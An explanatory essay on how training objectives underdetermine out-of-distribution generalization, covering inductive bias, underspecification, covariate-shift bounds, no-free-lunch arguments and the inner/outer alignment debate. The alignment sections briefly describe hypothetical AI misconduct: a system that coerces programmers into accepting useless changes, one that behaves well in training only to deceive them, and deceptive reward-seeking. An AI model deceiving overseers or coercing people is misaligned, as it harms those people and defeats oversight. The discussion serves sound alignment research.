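# Specifying intended generalization in training objectives

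## Objectives, training data and inductive bias

Machine learning produces a model by adjusting numbers, called weights, until the model scores well on a set of examples. The training objective defines this score. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a correct answer, called its label, and the objective is usually a loss, a measure of error averaged over the examples, which training tries to minimize. In reinforcement learning, the model picks actions in an environment, and the objective is a reward, whose average training tries to maximize. In both cases, the score depends only on the inputs or situations that occur in training, weighted by how often they occur. Those frequencies make up the training distribution. People then use the model on other inputs. Whoever wrote the loss or reward normally had an intended rule for how the model should behave on those inputs too,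 but the objective reflects that rule only to the extent that the training inputs reveal it.

Developers usually check a trained model with a held-out test, measuring its error on examples set aside at random before training. Since these examples come from the training distribution, a good score is evidence about further inputs of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple neural network to tell stars from moons, using images in which every star sat in the top right or bottom left and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network did well on held-out images with the same layout. Its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer went with category, because it had learned to classify by location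 instead of shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the held-out test, and more testing on similar images could not have distinguished them.

### Two features that always agree

A model with two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. It predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 from two input features, x1 and x2. In the training data, the features are always equal, and the label y equals both. The intended rule is "copy x1", where x1 can stand for the shape in the picture and x2 for its location.

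On a training example the model's error is (w1 + w2 − 1)·y. Unless every label is zero, the total squared-error loss is zero exactly when w1 + w2 = 1. So the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2) all fit the training data perfectly, and all are perfect on a held-out test as well. On the input (1, 0), which never occurs in training, the model predicts w1. The right answer is 1, but w1 can be any number in a zero-loss model. Replacing the loss with a reward of 1 minus the squared error changes none of this. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses linear equations with more unknowns than equations as its simplest case of underspecification, in which one training pipeline could return many models with equally good held-out scores.

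The same problem arises without linearity. If features and labels can only be 0 or 1, there are four possible inputs, and training covers two of them, (0, 0) with label 0 and (1, 1) with label 1. Four rules fit these examples: copy x1, copy x2, "1 if both are 1", and "1 if either is 1". On (1, 0), two of them give 1 and two give 0. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by counting. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs observed, k^(n−m) rules fit the observations, and at any unobserved input, an equal number of those rules give each of the k outputs.

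Something besides the data therefore has to determine which generalization the learner chooses. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias" and defined it, as quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. The usual term now is inductive bias. Experience with earlier problems does not remove the need for one. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the same count applies to a sequence of whole problems, so without some prior preference, the ones already solved imply nothing about the next.

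### How default settings break the tie

Gradient descent, the standard family of training algorithms, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In the example, w1 and w2 affect the loss only through their sum, so every step adds the same amount to each, and the difference w1 − w2 never changes. Starting from (0, 0), the weights increase equally and stop at (½, ½). The prediction on (1, 0) is then 0.5, which matches neither "copy x1" nor "copy x2".

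A designer can also add a regularizer, a term in the objective that penalizes some property of the model. A common one is the squared-weight or ridge penalty, λ(w1² + w2²), where λ sets its strength. If y² averages 1, the objective becomes (w1 + w2 − 1)² + λ(w1² + w2²), and its minimum lies at w1 = w2 = 1/(2 + λ). As λ shrinks towards zero, this minimum again tends to (½, ½), because the even split has the smallest sum of squares on the zero-loss line, ½ compared with 1 at (1, 0). Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, state that, in general, for squared error in a linear model, gradient descent from zero and a vanishing ridge penalty both lead to the best-fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. An inductive bias can therefore come from the algorithm without any corresponding term in the objective.

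The lasso instead penalizes absolute values, |w1| + |w2|. That total is 1 for every split of the weight between the two features, as long as neither weight is negative, so the lasso doesn't break the tie. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that with identical features any strictly convex penalty, such as the ridge, forces equal weights, while the lasso leaves a range of splits tied. Breheny works through nearly the same example with two training points in the lecture slides *High dimensional data analysis (BIOS 7240)*. The lasso has infinitely many solutions there, and adding a squared penalty leaves only the equal split.

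Inductive bias can also be described in terms of probability. A prior weights the possible rules before any data arrive, and many penalties correspond to a prior. Zou and Hastie note that the ridge penalty corresponds to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior on the model's weights. People also use "prior" loosely for a network's whole inductive bias, whether or not anyone has written down a probability.

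Suppose someone records the second feature in millimetres instead of centimetres, making its values ten times larger. A training input that used to be (1, 1) is now (1, 10), and zero loss requires w1 + 10·w2 = 1. The smallest sum of squares on that line is at w1 = 1/101 and w2 = 10/101. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the model predicts 1/101, or about 0.01. The change of units has moved the prediction from 0.5 almost all the way to that of "copy x2", although the world and the set of rules the model can express are the same. If the first feature had been rescaled instead, the prediction would have been 100/101, or about 0.99, which would look like success but would only reflect the choice of units. The lasso has a more extreme response to enlarging the second feature. It sets w1 to exactly zero, because a weight of 0.1 on x2 now has the same effect on the training inputs as a weight of 1 on x1.

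Statisticians know well that the effect of a penalty on coefficients depends on the features' units. The lecture notes *Penalized Models* give a line relating bill length to flipper length whose slope is 0.13 with flippers in millimetres, 3.3 in inches and 130,000 in kilometres. The fit is identical each time, but a penalty on the slope would differ greatly. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the convention is to standardize the features to the same spread before applying the ridge penalty. In the two-feature case, this removes the dependence on units but brings the prediction back to 0.5, which is still wrong.

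Neural networks show a similar bias. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated classification tasks from two hidden features, each of which predicted the label 90% of the time, and then amplified one of them. The trained networks relied more on the amplified feature, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was the less predictive one. In an image version, where the features set the colours of a circle and a square, a standard image network relied more on the circle as its relative size grew. Purely linear models showed almost none of this bias in these experiments, which may seem to contradict the calculations above. The likely explanation is that the two features sometimes disagreed in this training data, which was enough to determine a linear model's weights but not to remove the networks' bias.

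A different notion of simplicity might avoid the problem. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) propose favouring rules that depend on as few features as possible. Their example is a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. A rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow fits the photos perfectly, but it is less sparse because it needs one more feature than the sensible rule. In the two-feature example, the same standard excludes the even split but can't choose between "copy x1" and "copy x2", which use one feature each. The standard also depends on what counts as a feature. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1946 with the word "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue after it. In a language where "grue" was basic, "green" would be the contrived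 term. Aaronson and colleagues accept that the swapping rule could likewise be the natural one if the hypotheses were written differently. Ebtekar and colleagues go further, observing that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language.

### Penalties, examples and starting weights that carry the intention

A designer who knows that the model should not copy x2 can penalize w2 alone by adding the term λ·w2². The loss and the penalty are both zero at (1, 0), so that point is the minimum for every positive λ, whatever the units of x2, and the model predicts 1. Penalizing w1 alone would make it predict 0 just as reliably, and neither the training loss nor the held-out score would reveal the mistake. The method therefore depends on the designer knowing which feature matters.

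*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Its running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. Given points on a straight line, the penalized model fits a straight line, even though it could also fit a curve through them. Deleting the higher terms, or deleting x2, would be a hard restriction. With a light penalty on w2, the model could still use x2 if the training data showed that it mattered.

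Adding a training example can also break the tie. The input (1, 0) with label 1 requires w1 = 1, and the old examples then require w2 = 0. Only this pair of weights fits all the examples, so the units, the starting weights and a vanishing penalty no longer affect the result. One added example is enough only because the model is linear. Two of the four rules on 0s and 1s, "copy x1" and "1 if either is 1", also fit the new example but disagree on (0, 1). A model flexible enough to express both would also need a labeled example at (0, 1).

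The solution can also depend on the weights from which training starts. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (Gruber and Avron, 2024) gives a formula for linear regression with more weights than examples: gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution plus whatever part of the starting weights the training data cannot affect. In the example, that part is the difference between the weights, so a start at (a, b) leads to w1 = ½ + (a − b)/2. This matters for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. If earlier training on a related task, where only x1 carried information, left the weights at (0.6, 0), fine-tuning on the ambiguous data moves them to (0.8, 0.2), and the prediction on (1, 0) is 0.8. A ridge penalty of any positive strength removes this dependence on the starting weights,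 because gradient descent run to its limit then reaches the same solution from every start, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows. A penalty on distance from the starting weights would instead preserve the 0.8.

| What breaks the tie | Final weights (w1, w2) | Prediction when x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), or a vanishing squared-weight penalty | (½, ½) | 0.5 |
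| Vanishing absolute-value penalty | any split without negative weights | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Vanishing squared-weight penalty, x2 recorded at ten times its size | (1/101, 10/101) | about 0.01 |
| Vanishing squared-weight penalty, x1 recorded at ten times its size | (10/101, 1/101) | about 0.99 |
| Gradient descent from (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Squared penalty on w2 alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
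| Added training example (1, 0) with label 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

### Where the missing information could come from

A generic squared-weight penalty always determines an answer on the new input, but that answer depends on how the inputs are represented. To get the right answer, the designer can use a penalty or an example that expresses the intended rule. This is easy in a model with two weights. In a large network, no single weight represents "location instead of shape", and the designer often does not know which other rules the model could learn that fit the training data equally well. How much can the design of a loss or reward determine behaviour outside the training distribution, and how much depends on the learner's inductive biases?

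Training objectives and inductive bias overlap. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces a network's inductive bias to its architecture, starting weights, optimization algorithm, training procedure, early stopping, regularization and choice of loss. A regularizer, for example, is part of both the objective and the bias.

Information about the intended rule can enter training at several points. The objective can include a penalty against an unwanted rule, if someone can describe that rule in terms the training process can measure. The data can include inputs on which the intended rule and the alternatives give different outputs. The training procedure and the architecture can each favour one rule over another. Geirhos and colleagues remark, for example, that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. People can judge the right answers for unlabelled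 inputs, and training can use their judgements. The starting weights can also already contain the information from earlier training on other data.

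## Does a correct objective determine behaviour on new inputs?

Suppose a training objective contains no mistakes: every label is right, or every reward matches what the designer wanted in that situation. A model that scores well on it could still behave badly on new inputs. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training adjusts a model only through its scores on training inputs.
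2. Several rules score about equally well on those inputs.
3. These rules give different results on some inputs that the model meets later.
4. Something other than the score therefore determines which of the rules the model follows.

The two-feature model meets all three premises by construction. Real training may meet them only partly.

### How far the premises hold

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since gradient descent computes each update from scores on training inputs. But it covers only the score, and a designer might add a regularizer to the objective, such as a penalty on weights, that needs no inputs at all. What counts as a training input is also not always obvious. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions help determine which situations arise. And if developers keep training a system after release, deployment situations become training situations. Ngo (2022),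 in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, expects this to happen with very capable systems. Corrections would then arrive only after the system had acted, which is too late if a few actions can cause a catastrophe.

The number of rules that perform equally well in training depends on how varied the training inputs are. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines an agent's training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal under both on every training distribution. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained on labels that are always correct could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code that would fool the engineer. Improving the labels' accuracy would not help, because they are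 already perfect.

Exact ties are a special case. If the engineer would have mislabelled one training example in 10,000, the two policies would differ by 0.01 percentage points in training error. Whether training picked up that difference would depend on the amount of data, the model and how long training ran. A finite sample makes the ambiguity worse because, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out, far more predictors fit the sample than are optimal on the distribution it came from. Drawing more examples from the same distribution reduces this part of the problem but doesn't help with inputs that the distribution excludes, such as a star in the top left corner in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment.

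Two different rules that agree on every training input must disagree on some other input. How much this matters in practice for premise 3 depends on how often such inputs occur in deployment, which can range from never to nearly always.

The conclusion leaves open whether designers can control or predict the outcome. They choose the architecture, the starting weights and the order of training tasks, all of which are "something other than the score". *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies empirically how to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training pipeline. It reports results for agents trained with more than 100 pipelines, each tested in more than 250 out-of-distribution environments.

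### When training loss limits deployment loss

Under one condition, a low training loss does guarantee something about a different distribution. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training, q(x) its probability in deployment, and ℓ(x) the model's loss on it, which is never negative. Suppose that the right answer to each input stays the same and that no input is more than M times as likely in deployment as in training, so that q(x) ≤ M·p(x) everywhere. Then:

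expected deployment loss = Σ q(x)·ℓ(x) ≤ Σ M·p(x)·ℓ(x) = M × expected training loss

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) proves this inequality for classification error. Covariate shift means that the inputs' frequencies change while the labelling rule stays the same. With a training error of 0.1% and M = 100, deployment error is at most 10%. If one kind of input makes up 0.1% of training and 10% of deployment, a model that gets exactly those inputs wrong reaches this limit. To guarantee a deployment error of at most 1%, the developer would need to reduce training error to 0.01%.

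With the same 0.1% training error, the bound reaches 100% when M is 1,000, so from that point it no longer rules out any error rate. No finite M exists if an input occurs in deployment but never in training, such as (1, 0) in the two-feature model, because the training average gives that input's loss no weight.

If the expected training loss were exactly zero, the deployment loss would be zero for every finite M, and the objective would fully determine behaviour on every input that training covers, however rarely. But developers only measure loss on a sample. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on a million held-out examples. If its true error rate were above about three in a million, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Even at three in a million, the bound on deployment error is 30% if M is 100,000.

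M is also a crude measure, because a single input with an enormous ratio q(x)/p(x) can make it useless. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that theoretical work often assumes the ratio is bounded and that this may not hold in practice. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri study training in which each example's loss is multiplied by this ratio. They obtain guarantees even when the ratio is unbounded, if the average of its square is finite.

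Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a similar average for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model is trained on people's preferences between answers and then supplies the reward for training a language model. They prove that, if rewards run from 0 to 1, the reward model's estimate of the language model's average reward is off by at most C·√L. Here L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of its training data, and C is the square root of the average squared ratio. If the typical error √L is 0.01 and the trained language model produces only answers of a kind that made up one in 10,000 of the reward model's data, C is at least 100. The bound is then at least 1, the whole range of possible rewards. Optimization itself changes the distribution here, because it shifts the language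 model towards answers with high predicted reward, including any whose predicted reward is too high.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of what can happen when training and deployment inputs don't overlap. The inputs are points spaced equally along a line and numbered from zero. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and deployment contains only the even-numbered points, all with label 1. The labelling rule is technically the same in both, because no point has two labels. The learner chooses among threshold rules, which give label 1 to everything left of some cut-off and 0 to the rest. A different threshold is perfect for each set. As the spacing shrinks, the best training threshold gets nearly every deployment point wrong, even though the two sets of inputs are almost identical by the distance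 measure common in this field.

Ben-David and colleagues remark that giving every missing point a tiny probability in training would not change this result. M would then be finite but too large to be useful. They also show that reweighting training examples to resemble deployment inputs can greatly help on one task and greatly hurt on another, even when the training data are not enough to tell the two tasks apart.

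### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some researchers have used the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, to draw a more pessimistic conclusion about inputs that training doesn't cover. The theorem concerns a learning algorithm that uses a set of examples to estimate the target function, the true assignment of outputs to inputs. Only errors on inputs outside the examples count. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) restates the result that, under some common conditions on the loss, every algorithm has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible target functions. With two possible labels and error measured as the share of wrong answers, the expected error is 50%, the same as for random guessing.

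Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Any prediction is entirely right for one of the four possible combinations of answers, half right for two and entirely wrong for the last. If all four are equally likely, its average error is one half. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same count without assuming that the combinations are equally likely.

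In cross-validation, researchers compare algorithms on held-back parts of the data and choose the best performer. Wolpert considers "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the worst, and concludes that the two methods perform equally well on average over all target functions. He accepts that hardly any scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, and that functions on which it wins are difficult to construct.

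An obvious objection is that averaging uniformly over all functions treats every labelling of the unseen inputs as equally likely, so training data can't be informative about new kinds of input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an earlier criticism that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible. The assumption applies to every input missing from the training sample, so it would also rule out learning about held-out examples from the same distribution. Models do far better than chance on those examples, so the average over all functions is a poor description of the tasks people give them.

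Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how far real problems are from the average over all possible problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Very few possible data sets have low complexity: fewer than one in 500,000 strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular data sets far below the size expected of random labels. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and language models with random, untrained weights shared this bias towards simplicity. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, even generalized on click-prediction and airline-delay data rearranged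 into images.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue on theoretical grounds, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, that one general bias towards simplicity is enough for all problems with structure. Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind assume a particular prior over problems. He stresses that a non-uniform world does not by itself favour any given algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of target functions, and for every distribution that favours one algorithm there is another that favours its competitor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since Wolpert has given no reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds in this way. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't require averaging over problems. For any learner that takes only data as input, there is some situation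 where it does badly and another such learner does well, so every learner of this kind must have an inductive bias.

The argument by premises requires only the weaker claim. The evidence about simplicity explains why inductive bias so often gives good results on held-out data, but it gives much less reason to expect good results when the inputs shift. Goldblum and colleagues themselves treat a trained model's failures on out-of-distribution inputs as a separate question from which learning problems a learner can solve. Even in a world full of simple patterns, two simple rules can agree throughout training. For example, "classify by location" is at least as simple as "classify by shape", so a preference for simplicity could favour it.

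### What counts as the objective

AI alignment researchers often divide failures into outer alignment failures, where the objective was wrong, and inner alignment failures, where the objective was right but the model learned to pursue something else. If a model misbehaves after training on a correct objective, whether that counts as an inner failure depends on what "the objective" includes.

Wentworth (2020), in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, treats the training distribution as part of the objective, because training maximizes an average over that distribution. His proof considers any model that behaves badly in deployment. Either the model was optimal in training, in which case the objective was wrong because it gave its highest score to a bad model, or the training algorithm failed to find the best model. So when optimization succeeds, every failure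 under a shift in inputs is a failure of the objective. Wentworth's example is birth control. Evolution selected humans for reproducing in their ancestral environment, where wanting birth control did not reduce reproduction because none existed. That objective differs from reproducing in the modern environment. He adds that a virus, which has no goals, can fail in the same way when it leaves the island whose rodents it evolved to infect.

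In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo objected that no training environment can contain every danger, so this definition would make practically every deployment problem an outer failure. Wentworth replied that the training and deployment environments need not be identical as long as the training procedure can handle the shifts that matter. He mentioned one method with this aim, causal structure learning, which is meant to identify which variables influence which.

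Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction, defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is aligned with human intentions (*Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, 2020). He averages performance over all data, including situations that never appeared in training. He and Wentworth would therefore classify the failure of the network that sorted stars and moons by location differently, even if they agreed about everything it did and why. The network was optimal on the training images, so by Wentworth's definition the objective was at fault. It would lose points on the full range of possible images, so by Hubinger's definition it generalized wrongly from a good objective.

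Hubinger's definition requires the reward to have a value in every situation. Hubinger concedes that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept when it isn't. An example from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, shows how easily this happens. An AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and gets a reward whenever a human programmer accepts one. During training, the programmers judge every request correctly. After deployment, the system imprisons people and forces them to accept useless changes. What happened in training fits two descriptions of the objective equally well. If the objective was "a programmer accepts the change", the forced acceptances would have earned a high reward, and the failure is outer. If it was "the change is useful, in a programmer's judgement", they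 would not have, and the failure is inner.

Shah put this story to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers, and most of them called it an outer failure. In another version, the system had written useful requests during training solely to deceive the programmers, and almost everyone called that an inner failure. The second version only adds detail to the first, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Shah concluded that "outer" and "inner" are more useful as names for parts of a plan to build an aligned system than as categories of failure.

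Ngo's post raises a similar difficulty with asking what the original reward function would give in a new environment. This works if the environments are similar, or if a program computes the reward in both, as with the coin-collecting agent discussed in the next section. With larger shifts, there can be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function. Ngo also points out that the answer cannot explain the misbehaviour, because a reward the model never received in training had no effect on its weights. The rewards it did receive and its inductive biases did affect them, so Ngo proposes asking which of these was the main cause of the misbehaviour. The failure is outer if correcting a few training rewards would have prevented it, and inner if even large changes to the rewards would not have. This makes the distinction a matter of degree, because both causes contribute to everything the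 model does. If all the training rewards were already right, the designer has to add new situations or change the biases.

According to the summary in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), Alex Turner criticizes the strategy of first capturing what people want in a loss function and then getting the AI to care only about optimizing that loss. He argues that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or rests on an unnecessary assumption. On this view, a training objective need not completely describe what people want, as long as training on it produces a model that behaves well.

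### Which disagreements are about facts

Whether the training distribution counts as part of the objective is a matter of definition. In an update to his post, Wentworth said that Hubinger and Ngo used "inner alignment" for all generalization errors, whether or not the model pursues goals. He found their definitions reasonable but misleadingly named. He restated his conclusion in their terms, saying that a good objective, no generalization error and full optimization together give an aligned system. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends stating openly what the reward function is responsible for and what the training process is responsible for, which would settle the dispute about the stars and moons without new experiments.

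Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Wentworth thinks a training procedure can be made robust to the shifts that matter without reproducing them in training, and experiments can test this for any particular kind of shift. Ngo expects highly capable systems to have strong inductive biases towards unwanted goals. One reason he gives is that a system with such a goal could earn full reward by acting deceptively during training. Another is that a system able to do many tasks can extend its goals to very unfamiliar tasks in many ways, and its designers have little control over which it adopts. If he is right, changing the rewards may have little effect on what such a system does in new situations. He suggests testing this by tracing a model's misbehaviour back to individual training examples and seeing how much those examples would have to change to prevent it.

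## Equal scores, different behaviour

Models trained in the same way often behave differently on new inputs, even when their held-out scores are almost identical. When this happens, the objective and the data have not fully determined how the models behave. Developers can check for this by running a training process several times and comparing the resulting models.

### Underspecification and structural failure

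D'Amour and colleagues apply the term "underspecification" to a whole pipeline: the type of model, the training data, the training algorithm and the held-out test. An underspecified pipeline could return many models whose error on the training distribution is close to the lowest possible, though not necessarily equal. These models may include one that follows the intended rule.

Sometimes, though, the best possible training score requires an unwanted feature. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would score worse on such data. In deployment the network would help make the diagnosis, so the ink would probably be missing.

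In the ink example, lowering the loss favours the wrong rule, so the designer has to change the data or the objective. With underspecification, the intended rule already scores about as well as any other, so choosing it should sacrifice little or no accuracy. For example, in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict ten-year survival for prostate cancer patients, using records of 85,432 people. Both a neural network and a model built from decision trees sometimes predicted better survival at a more advanced cancer stage, with all other features equal, which contradicts clinical experience. Vallon and colleagues then asked clinicians which features should affect survival in only one direction, and built the answers into the tree model as constraints. The constrained model performed as well as the unconstrained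 one.

Two versions of a standard epidemic model can fit early case counts equally well and still predict very different peaks. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. In the first weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The rate is 0.1 a day if β is 0.2 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.6 and D is 2, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data and obtained forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of D used in the fitting. The simulated epidemic followed the model exactly, so the error did not come from a wrong model.

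D'Amour and colleagues also found a real counterpart to the two features that always agree. Genetic risk scores are usually linear models, and many of the genetic variants they use are so highly correlated that researchers keep only one from each cluster. The team built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. The scores performed similarly on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best score on British data would have done little to help find one that transferred.

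### Retraining with a new seed

A large neural network has too many near-optimal versions to list, so D'Amour and colleagues sample some by training the same network repeatedly and changing only something that should not matter. This is usually the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They first confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal, then run stress tests, evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal a particular property. A stress test might use one subgroup of patients, photographs from a different source, or pairs of sentences that differ in one word. They also check whether held-out scores predict the differences between models, and whether those differences are larger than chance would produce.

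The table gives some of their results for image classifiers and for BERT, a language model. They pretrained BERT from five different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and BiT is a larger one pretrained on about 300 million images. SD is the standard deviation across runs.

| Model and task | Runs | Held-out result | Stress test result |
|---|---|---|---|
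| ResNet-50, classifying photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct (SD 0.1 points) | 19.7% on heavily pixelated images (SD 2.4 points) |
| BiT, classifying photographs | 30 | 86.2% correct (SD 0.1 points) | 46.2% on images with altered contrast (SD 1.9 points) |
| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | correlation with the share of women in each occupation of 0.3 to 0.7 |
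| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | the same correlation, 0.26 to 0.51 |

The spread among the ResNet-50 models was about 20 times larger on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which models would do best on the pixelated ones. Pairs of these models gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

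However, most of the damage from pixelation was common to all 50 models. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while changing the seed typically changed a model's accuracy by two or three. The main cause must therefore be something the models share, such as their architecture or training images.

For BERT, the stress test measured reliance on gender stereotypes. In the similarity task, it compared how similar the model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. Some models' ratings closely tracked the actual share of women in each job and others' tracked it much less closely, although the models scored about equally on the ordinary test.

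D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. Performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, a difference with about a 0.7% probability of arising by chance. Two of the networks were similarly well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on the fifth. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied noticeably between networks for some skin types, but the variation was hard to explain by small samples for only one type, and D'Amour and colleagues describe that result as exploratory.

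### Language models and reward models

Seeds can also determine which grammatical rule a language model learns. Turning "the dog that can bark has slept" into a question requires moving an auxiliary verb to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, "can", whereas a hierarchical rule correctly moves the auxiliary of the main clause, "has". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) compares models trained with different seeds on data from which a model could learn either rule. Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentence types were consistent across seeds. On new types, some runs settled on one rule or the other, while others kept switching between them during training, so their final rule depends partly on when training stops.

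Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models on addition using hundreds of random seeds. The training sums had at most 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many model sizes, accuracy on the longer sums fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so the average over seeds would describe few individual models.

Greater size or more data can remove such splits. Zhao and colleagues also took a language model with half a billion weights, randomized its last layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. A model three times larger did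 the same with only 10% questions. This variation differs from the grammar case because the training data did show the right format, so the unsuccessful runs had failed to learn something that the objective rewarded.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained from different random seeds disagree when predicting the next word or word fragment. The models first became more alike, then diverged, and then, except for the smaller ones, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, which suggests that scale makes the learned probabilities more stable, at least on average. An average can still hide disagreement about unusual inputs, and the models agreed less on infrequent words.

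Experiments with larger models in 2026 suggest that fine-tuning determines some properties much more reliably than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights, differing only in seed, all produced reasoning entirely in Greek and of similar length (132 to 152 words). Their accuracy varied by more than the largest effect the study found from changing the data or training recipe, which was 6.3 percentage points. Confirming that effect would have taken about 11 seeds for each version. Researchers comparing one run of each version could easily have mistaken a difference caused by the seed for an improvement in the recipe.

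The variation is sometimes small. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models by five methods, with three seeds each, and measured one value preference. The typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. The test questions were of the kind used in training, where the objective has the most direct influence, so the results are only weak evidence about variation on unfamiliar questions.

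Seeds matter for safety-relevant behaviour too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested showed it consistently across seeds. Some of the other ten may never have shown it, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the seed.

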